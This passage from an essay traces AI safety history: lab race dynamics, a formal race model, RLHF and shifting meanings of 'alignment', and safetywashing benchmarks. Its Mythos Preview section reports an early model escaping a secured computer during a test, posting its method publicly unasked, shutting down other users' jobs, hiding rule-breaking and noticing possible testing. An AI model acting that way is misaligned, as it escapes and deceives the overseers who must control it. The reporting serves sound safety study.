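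Sutskever and Brockman soon came to worry about Musk having control, too. In September 2017 they wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create one, but thought the company structure under negotiation would let Musk do the same. Musk left OpenAI in early 2018.

OpenAI comes much closer to inversion than DeepMind does. The people who first warned about AI had advised against an arms race, but Altman and Musk cited the danger as a reason to start another laboratory that would try to build advanced AI first. They followed another part of the advice by making OpenAI a nonprofit that would hold AI for the world, which resembles Bostrom's common good principle, though OpenAI later took in commercial investors.

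It is harder to say whether the fear changed what they did. Altman's email was a pitch to a very rich man who had been warning about AI in public, so it made sense to appeal to that fear whether or not Altman shared it. Musk had other motives too. He was angry about losing DeepMind, and Mallaby describes him as wanting to be the dominant industrialist of the century. But Musk also told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion to the nonprofit and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. An ordinary investor would not have done that, which suggests that Musk's fear, or his dislike of Google, did influence his actions.

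### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of about 15 engineers and scientists left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, thought Microsoft's investment was making the lab too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others tried to have the board remove Altman, and left after that failed. The group planned to build AI under much tighter controls.

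In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic predicted very rapid AI progress with very large effects, and called for many public and private organizations to support safety research. It gives its reason for building AI most directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic admits to a "peculiar position", because it develops a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

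This is a more careful version of Altman's argument. Anthropic argues that if AI is inevitable, it should have a place at the frontier, whereas Altman and Musk wanted to be first. It also wants to be there for research, since some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable models, which outsiders cannot easily study. But to stay at the frontier, a laboratory has to keep pace with its rivals, including those it considers reckless, and it needs enough customers and investors to pay for this.

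Anthropic's bet could fail, and most of the people who would bear the loss have not agreed to it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic justifies its actions overall. He thinks the most important question is whether its approach will work, and he accepts the reply "compared to what alternative?" only some of the time. If the approach has a high chance of ending in disaster, arguing that a competitor would have done worse is a weak defense unless that competitor really would have gone ahead.

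### A model of the race

Two of the originators had already studied what happens when several teams compete to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of such a race two years before OpenAI began.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The smaller μ is, the less capability affects who wins and the more a team can gain by taking risks.

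Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cut costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance when

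*s* = μ/(*en*)

as long as μ is less than *en*. If μ is larger than that, every team chooses total safety.

A race becomes more dangerous as more teams join. Each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less reason to worry about causing a disaster. But cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by just as much.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping to *s* − Δ, which is then also the runner-up's expected value. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *se* is greater than Δ, so the leader goes no higher than *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when both sides know that the race is close. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses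 a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

In the intermediate case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. It then chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can therefore be careful, while weak teams take risks to make up for their lower capability.

With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
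|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger by making a weak team less likely to win. When capability matters little (low μ) and enmity is also low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. A race in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own, is never more dangerous than either.

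Armstrong and colleagues concluded that groups should build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims and, above all, merge. Someone who took their advice in 2015 would have tried to join or influence DeepMind before starting a competitor to it.

But the model can't refute the founders' argument, because it assumes that all teams fear disaster equally and differ only in capability, which rules out a safer newcomer. It does show that people who sincerely fear a disaster can still end up running a large risk of one. A founder who relies on good intentions needs some reason to think they will withstand pressure that would weaken anyone else's.

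The launch of ChatGPT is an example of that pressure. Laboratories had been fairly cautious about releasing chatbots, and Anthropic had built one without releasing it. According to *Book review*, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in 2022 because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release its own. A false belief that a rival is close behind affects a leader in the same way as a true one. Even though Anthropic had held back, its existence sped up OpenAI. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and by June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was worrying about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories.

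### When every founder expects to be safer

A made-up example puts back what the race model leaves out, the founder who believes that her laboratory will be safer than the others.

One laboratory is building advanced AI, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Ana thinks she could build it with a 10 per cent risk. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of building it first, and she accepts that her entry will make every laboratory hurry, adding 3 percentage points to each one's risk. The risk will then be 23 per cent if the existing laboratory wins and 13 per cent if she does, for an average of 18 per cent. She enters because this is lower than 20 per cent.

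Ben sees no reason to think that Ana's laboratory is safer than the other one, and he puts the current risk at 23 per cent. He believes that his own laboratory would have a base risk of 10 per cent, that his entry would add 3 points to everyone's risk, and that he would have a one-third chance of winning. If he enters, he estimates that the other two laboratories would each have a risk of 26 per cent and his own would have 16 per cent. The average is (26 + 26 + 16)/3, or about 22.7 per cent. This is slightly lower than 23, so he enters too.

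If no laboratory is in fact safer than the others, the risk is now 26 per cent. Two people each acted to reduce the danger and made no arithmetic mistakes, but together they raised it by 6 percentage points.

Ana and Ben both followed the rule of entering if their chance of winning, multiplied by their safety advantage, is greater than the risk that entry adds. The product is 5 points for Ana and about 3.3 for Ben, and the added risk is 3 points for each. A third founder with the same beliefs but a one-in-four chance of winning would get 2.5 points and stay out.

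Ben's decision depends on his distrust of Ana. If he believed her laboratory was as safe as she thinks it is, he would put the current risk at 18 per cent. His own entry would raise it to (26 + 16 + 16)/3, or about 19.3 per cent, so he would do better to work for her. The argument therefore leads to a series of new laboratories only when each founder trusts their own caution and doubts that of earlier founders.

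Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory "began with people saying, we mustn't destroy humanity". DeepMind's founders had talked about the danger for years, but OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders then did not trust OpenAI. Both groups may have had good grounds, since Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google and Altman had taken Microsoft's money. But a new laboratory that will need the same kind of funding should expect some of the same pressure.

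The argument is still valid. If Ana and Ben are both right about themselves, the final risk is 19.3 per cent, slightly below the initial 20 per cent. Ana's entry helps if her true advantage is more than 6 points, and Ben's, by his own estimate, helps if his is more than 9. But nobody can measure in advance either these advantages or the 3 points of risk that each entry adds. The people who think most highly of their own caution are also the most likely to enter, so founders as a group will probably overestimate how cautious they are.

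### Would the race have come anyway?

Defenders of the laboratories have good evidence that companies wanted AI for reasons unrelated to safety. In the fall of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognize objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction, in which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid, and stopped it at $44 million to go to Google. Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. *Book review* reports that by late 2012 even Thiel had lost interest in putting more money into DeepMind, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. All this happened before OpenAI existed, and researchers at Google went on to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mallaby leans toward thinking that a race was inevitable.

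Altman's wish for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first had some basis, because people who did not fear the outcome might have led such a race. At Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015, Google's chief executive Larry Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", Metz and colleagues report.

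Safety-minded founders also changed how the industry behaves. DeepMind's founders made Google accept a ban on military use of their technology and an independent ethics board. Facebook offered more money but refused those terms, although Mallaby's reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly for its computers. Neither condition lasted. Still, if the chief executives in the race had considered the danger silly, they probably would not have signed a statement about human extinction or published thresholds for dangerous abilities. Far fewer researchers inside the laboratories might also have had permission to look for problems.

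Critics reply that saying AI would be built "anyway" confuses whether it would be built with when. The journalist Karen Hao makes the most detailed case in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Google's head of AI research urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did so only after the release of ChatGPT frightened them more than two years later. Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily. Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, would have scaled up language models so early.

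People worried about safety were at the center of that work. Amodei was overseeing safety research at OpenAI when he took up language models, partly because he wanted a system capable enough to discuss human values. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, might be dangerous, and a larger model could be more so. Hao reports that Amodei saw this danger as a reason for OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He expected the lead to give the company time to make the model safe before others caught up.

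This is a clear case of inversion, because Amodei used the danger itself as the reason for speed. His argument also appears to have changed what OpenAI did. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but he prevailed, with help from others who wanted to try something ambitious or raise the company's profile. The plan worked badly on its own terms. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and published papers on how it had built the model and how performance improves with scale, which showed competitors what to try next. DeepMind put more into language models partly because of GPT-3.

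The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book also rejects the idea that the AI race is inevitable. In the reviewer's reading, Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China, though people now often cite China as the reason it cannot stop. The reviewer adds that governments more hostile to each other than today's have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons.

Hao's evidence shows that Google delayed, but not that it would have kept delaying. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, so training a model like GPT-3 would eventually have become an easy decision for any large company. A delay of a few years is plausible, but not a permanent one, and nobody has a good way to estimate the length more precisely. Defenders can add that researchers learned much about safety from real language models that they could not have learned from theory, and that starting later on faster computers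 might have made progress more sudden. Critics can reply that the originators had always wanted more time because they thought the theory would take so long.

The safety movement probably did speed up AI, mainly through OpenAI. The evidence that it also did so through DeepMind is weaker, since it rests on one introduction that Hassabis may not have needed. Anthropic joined a race already under way, and its separate effect on the pace is hard to see, apart from the rumor about its chatbot. The defense gives good reasons to think somebody would have built large language models, but a much weaker justification for building them in 2020.

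The claim that AI is "coming regardless" also means different things depending on who makes it. Bostrom was forecasting what others would do when he made it in 2003, while Altman, in 2015, was partly describing what he was about to do himself. Anthropic has much better evidence for the claim in 2026, because several rich companies now have advanced models and the rest could continue if any one of them stopped. Some of that evidence exists because people who accepted the claim earlier acted on it.

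## How "alignment" came to mean a helpful product

In 2014 "alignment" referred to an unsolved problem about machines smarter than people. By 2022 OpenAI was using the word for a training method that made its language models follow customers' instructions, and developers now publish alignment results alongside new products. Much of the change came through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that safety researchers developed and product teams turned out to need.

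### From good outcomes to good intentions

Russell's and MIRI's early definitions were broad, and Yudkowsky's was broader still. He used "alignment" for all research that would help make running a very advanced AI turn out well. That covers almost anything, even teaching an AI more about politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, preferred a more clearly defined problem. He had been calling his subject "AI control", but he changed the name to "alignment" that year because people at MIRI suggested it as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He defined an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He later called this "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of the term.

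Intent alignment does not require competence. An assistant still counts as aligned in this sense if it books the wrong flight because it misread a timetable, but not if it books the right flight only to win trust it plans to abuse. The definition also does not require the operators' goals to be good.

Few AI researchers outside the safety community cared about any of this until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often ignored instructions, although it had the skills to carry them out. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger (2026) gives the example of a user who wants the French word for "apple". The user could type "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", then "Apple ->", and expect the model to continue with "Pomme". People who enjoyed such tricks could get a lot out of GPT-3, but most customers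 wanted to ask a question and get an answer.

Researchers now saw a gap between what a model could do and what it did when asked. Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls that a problem most of the field had dismissed as nonsense became central almost overnight. As the word "alignment" spread, many newcomers used it to mean getting language models to do what we want, whereas the older problem was getting an AI to *want* to do what we want.

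### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early use of RLHF on a commercial language model. The team trained versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI and called them InstructGPT.

OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts that customers had submitted or the contractors had made up. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

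Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so one ranking produces a lot of data. People can also often recognize a good answer they could not have written.

The researchers used the rankings to train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines how likely the model thinks it is that a contractor would prefer answer A to answer B:

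P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if A leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

In the last step, optimization, InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to earn higher scores. This can go wrong because the scores only approximate what people want. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive-sounding text. Descriptions of wedding parties scored highest, so the model turned every prompt into one.

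To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from the version trained on demonstrations. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximize was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [*p*new(*y* | *x*) / *p*old(*y* | *x*)]

where *p* is the probability that each version gives the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as before costs about 2.3β points. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because the model was otherwise getting worse at tasks such as translation.

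None of these steps determines what the contractors reward. The mathematics is the same whether they favor refusals to help with a crime or snappier advertising copy, so one technique could serve two purposes.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains the safety purpose of RLHF. Nobody knew how to write human values as a formula, so the simplest plausible plan was to have people evaluate what an AI does and train it on their evaluations. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and because a deceptive AI could behave well until it was too late to correct it. He meant RLHF as groundwork for methods in which AI systems help people judge. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on costly human evaluations was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. The first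 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots.

OpenAI's customers wanted something simpler. They were paying for a model that could write a product description or summarize a report, and they wanted it to do so when asked.

### What InstructGPT's makers meant by "aligned"

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should add no new facts, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41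 per cent of the time.

The people judging the models preferred the small one because it was better at giving customers what they had asked for, even though it knew no more than the large one. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models, and a manager who cared only about sales could have approved the project for the same reason.

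"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" defined its aim as models that act in accordance with users' intentions, which it took to mean being helpful, honest and harmless, a formula adapted from Amanda Askell and colleagues. The researchers could measure only part of this. Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match what it believes, and nobody could see what GPT-3 believed, so they checked whether its statements were true. They stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful because the contractors had to guess too much about how someone would use the answer. Instead they asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

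Although Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize truth and harmlessness in the final evaluations, they put helpfulness to the user first during training. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. The researchers called this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that this work differed from the older problem, writing that they were not directly facing the difficulties that arise only with superhuman systems. They defended the choice on the grounds that work on existing models shows what succeeds and what doesn't. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", they answered that it was mainly the contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. Customers influenced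 the model through their prompts, and OpenAI had drawn its first customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. A customer might also want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may be bad for those people. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

So they narrowed the word openly and gave their reasons, but other people did not always repeat the qualifications. Nate Soares, who had helped write MIRI's 2014 agenda, was already complaining in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". In 2023 Jessica Dai argued in the magazine Reboot that people who believed they were averting human extinction were really working on "building a product that people will pay for".

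Today's definitions still vary. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, gives his personal view that alignment is not about loving humanity but about "robust reasonable compliance". Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* defines it more broadly, as an AI's goals and behavior matching people's values, rules and intentions, even in new situations. This definition includes preventing deception, but it doesn't specify which people should decide when they disagree.

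Developers' tests combine old and new meanings of "alignment". In 2026 Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview for hidden goals and attempts to undermine safeguards, which MIRI's founders would have recognized as their subject. The alignment summary for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, also covers flattery, invented facts and "wet blanket" responses. Anthropic included needless refusals when it assessed Claude Opus 4.8. Customers dislike all four of these behaviors, and some of the scores may improve simply because models become more capable.

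### What Krueger thinks the word hides

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, the same person might have said the opposite. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "alignment" as the more specific term for work on existential risk, because "safety" had come to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

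His more serious complaint is that the mixed meanings let people sound reassuring without saying anything false. A developer who reports that a model is "very aligned" may mean that it behaved well in tests, but listeners may think somebody has established what it will do outside them. Krueger calls establishing this the assurance problem and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train a model by rewarding and correcting its behavior rather than programming its goals, so they have to infer what it has learned. RLHF can't solve this problem on its own, because the contractors see only the model's answers, and an honest assistant could give the same answers as a deceptive one that is waiting to act differently.

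Alignment is also a matter of degree. No current model is perfectly aligned, so "solving alignment" suggests an endpoint that existing methods can't reach. People need to know how much misbehavior is tolerable, and Krueger says nobody does. How much is tolerable depends on what the AI is for. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that runs a business and guesses what its owner would want next has to understand the owner's values. If it gets them slightly wrong, the owner may be unable to take back control. Researchers who call today's models fairly aligned usually have something closer to the translation app in mind. Developers also plan to have AI build smarter AI, which could work quite differently from any system on which people have tested existing alignment methods.

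Even if an AI obeys perfectly, it matters whom it obeys. Krueger worries about AI aligned with companies that care mainly about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. Andrew Critch similarly argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that nobody can tell whether purely technical work, including alignment research, will help or hinder human flourishing unless they have a model of how people, businesses and governments will use it.

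Krueger observes that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is, which is a reason to suspect that careless speech is not the only cause. Developers benefit if the public hears the stronger claim, but a word that makes a product sound safe will spread even if no one plans to mislead.

### Was there an original meaning to lose?

Christiano had answered people who complained that AI companies had corrupted the word before Krueger wrote his posts. In his view, "alignment" never meant preventing AI from killing everyone. Russell's and MIRI's definitions were broader than that, as was Bostrom's control problem, which concerns any conflict between a superintelligence and the people who build it. Some critics of OpenAI were treating one case they cared about as the whole subject.

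Christiano blamed the safety community for defining its terms badly. He objected most to Yudkowsky's use of "alignment" for whatever makes advanced AI turn out well. If the word covers everything that matters, anyone can call their favorite problem the real alignment problem, and a dispute about facts becomes a dispute about a word. Christiano suggested classifying work that teaches a language model to understand instructions as capabilities work, and work that trains it to follow instructions it already understands as alignment.

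The critic he was debating pointed out that, however Bostrom worded his definition of the control problem, his discussion was plainly about existential risk, and he was not thinking of harms such as gender bias. But the critic also retreated to the smaller claim that *some* of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability. In a separate exchange about the term's history, Christiano accepted an early text by Yudkowsky as evidence that the very broad usage was older than he had thought.

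Christiano is right that "alignment" had no pure meaning to corrupt, since the early authors disagreed about how much it covered. But they were all concerned with machines powerful enough that a mistake might be impossible to correct, and calling such a machine aligned meant that people could safely hand it power. The critics can still point to a change, because the word doesn't imply this when it is applied to a chatbot that its maker can switch off.

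Christiano's own definition is also more demanding than the way companies measure alignment. His definition concerns what a system is *trying* to do, but InstructGPT's contractors could rate only what it did. OpenAI was working on a problem that he recognizes as alignment, but good ratings did not show that the company had solved it. This is Krueger's assurance problem again, and it arises even if no one has misappropriated the term.

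### Did RLHF speed up the race?

A more serious accusation than narrowing the word "alignment" is that RLHF helped start the commercial race that the originators had warned against. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Christiano published his defense of RLHF eight weeks later.

He argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income at the time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back could make later progress more abrupt, because people would underestimate what AI could do until they suddenly found out. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by perhaps a few days, and that this made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate it in those years, though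 not one of the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He regarded RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to its being free and easy to use, to improvements in the underlying model, and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

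They had only a little evidence to argue over. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was modestly better, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for insulting and threatening its users. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, called the chatbot "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not have all the same faults.

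Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka thought that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that more of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that a race between Google and Microsoft might have large effects. Both figures were guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller unless the product would have failed without it.

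Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which is true of most science. But that applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so his defense rests on a judgment that an early start on harder safety problems was worth more than the time lost to faster AI. He also conceded that safety researchers were more open to criticism for helping to train large language models at all. On Hao's account of GPT-3, that may have sped up the race by years, compared with weeks for RLHF.

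By the four-question test, RLHF is not a case of inversion. Christiano recommended developing the technique, and OpenAI developed it. MIRI's 2014 agenda did not advise against making language models useful. Ouyang and colleagues said that alignment research benefits from systems in real use, but they did not cite the dangers of AI as a reason for OpenAI to sell more of it. RLHF probably helped intensify a race that the originators feared, but this was a side effect of work that many of them supported.

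### The best-aligned model is also the riskiest

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released.

Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A skilled and careful guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks, and each failure does three times as much damage. The expected damage is then 15 times as high.

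The failures Anthropic reported were rare but serious. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another early version, told to stop one evaluation, also shut down similar jobs belonging to other users. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic saw no incidents this severe in the final version and found no sign that any version was pursuing a hidden goal.

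Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to comparing the AI to a mountain guide. Climbers choose to go up the mountain, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane, with the AI as its engine. The objection shows that Anthropic's explanation of why the risk is higher leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to it, though it doesn't refute that explanation.

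The two statements are compatible, because "best-aligned" refers to how the model tends to behave and "risk" to what could happen when people use it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this distinction in *Claude Mythos* when he calls the model's "mundane alignment" excellent. But a ranking can't show that a model is aligned in the older sense, since the best-aligned model so far may still fall short.

The system card also reports that Anthropic's staff had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" and "accordingly" used the model widely, often with more access and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before wider internal use, and these found no coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much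 risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

This comes closer to inversion than RLHF did. The originators wanted people to withhold power from a machine until they knew it was aligned. Here, a machine's apparent alignment became a reason to supervise it less before anyone had good enough tests. But Anthropic was trying to follow the rule, and it found the problems because it kept monitoring the model. Anthropic lacked the assurance that Krueger describes. Another weakness of the tests was that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that it still had a reasonably full understanding of the model. Verma and Tkeshelashvili think it makes such tests a weaker basis for policy, and want more weight on monitoring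 after release.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". The new model had misbehaved less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the company's automated audit. Anthropic raised the estimate because incidents that had come to light in cybersecurity tests left it less certain about how its models behave.

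## How safety scores can rise because models get more capable

Developers mostly report safety as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A safety score can go up because a developer has worked on safety, or because a new model is better at answering questions in general. Safetywashing means presenting gains from general ability as the result of safety work. Accusations of it were hard to check until *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability.

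"Safetywashing", a paper written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction, called for "differential safety progress", work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. Researchers can't use a benchmark to identify such work if every larger model does better on it.

### Measuring how far safety follows capability

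The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, such as a math test. Benchmarks use different scales, so the researchers standardize every column. If *x* is a model's score, *m* the average score on that benchmark and *s* the standard deviation, the standardized score is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

They then combine the columns into a single capability score:

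capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models when the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. A benchmark whose scores correlate with scores on the others gets a larger weight.

Finally, they rank the models twice, by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark, and compare the rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

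ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Every safety benchmark is scored so that a higher number is meant to indicate a safer model.

Here are five invented models, with two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
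|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 55 | 45 |

With two positively correlated tests, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model D is 0.71 standard deviations above average in knowledge and exactly average in math, so its capability score is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5.

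From least to most capable, the models are A, C, B, D, E. The truthfulness test gives the same order with D and E swapped, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the order is B, E, A, C, D, so Σ*d*² = 22 and ρ = −0.1. A company that replaced model C with model E could announce a 15-point gain in truthfulness without having worked on truthfulness, although its jailbreak score would fall by 20 points.

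### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models, using 12 capability benchmarks. They separately applied it to 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants. A single component accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' capability results. In the main results, scores on about half of the roughly 20 safety tests for language models closely tracked capability.

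For comparison, the study cites a correlation of 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Subject | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
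| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
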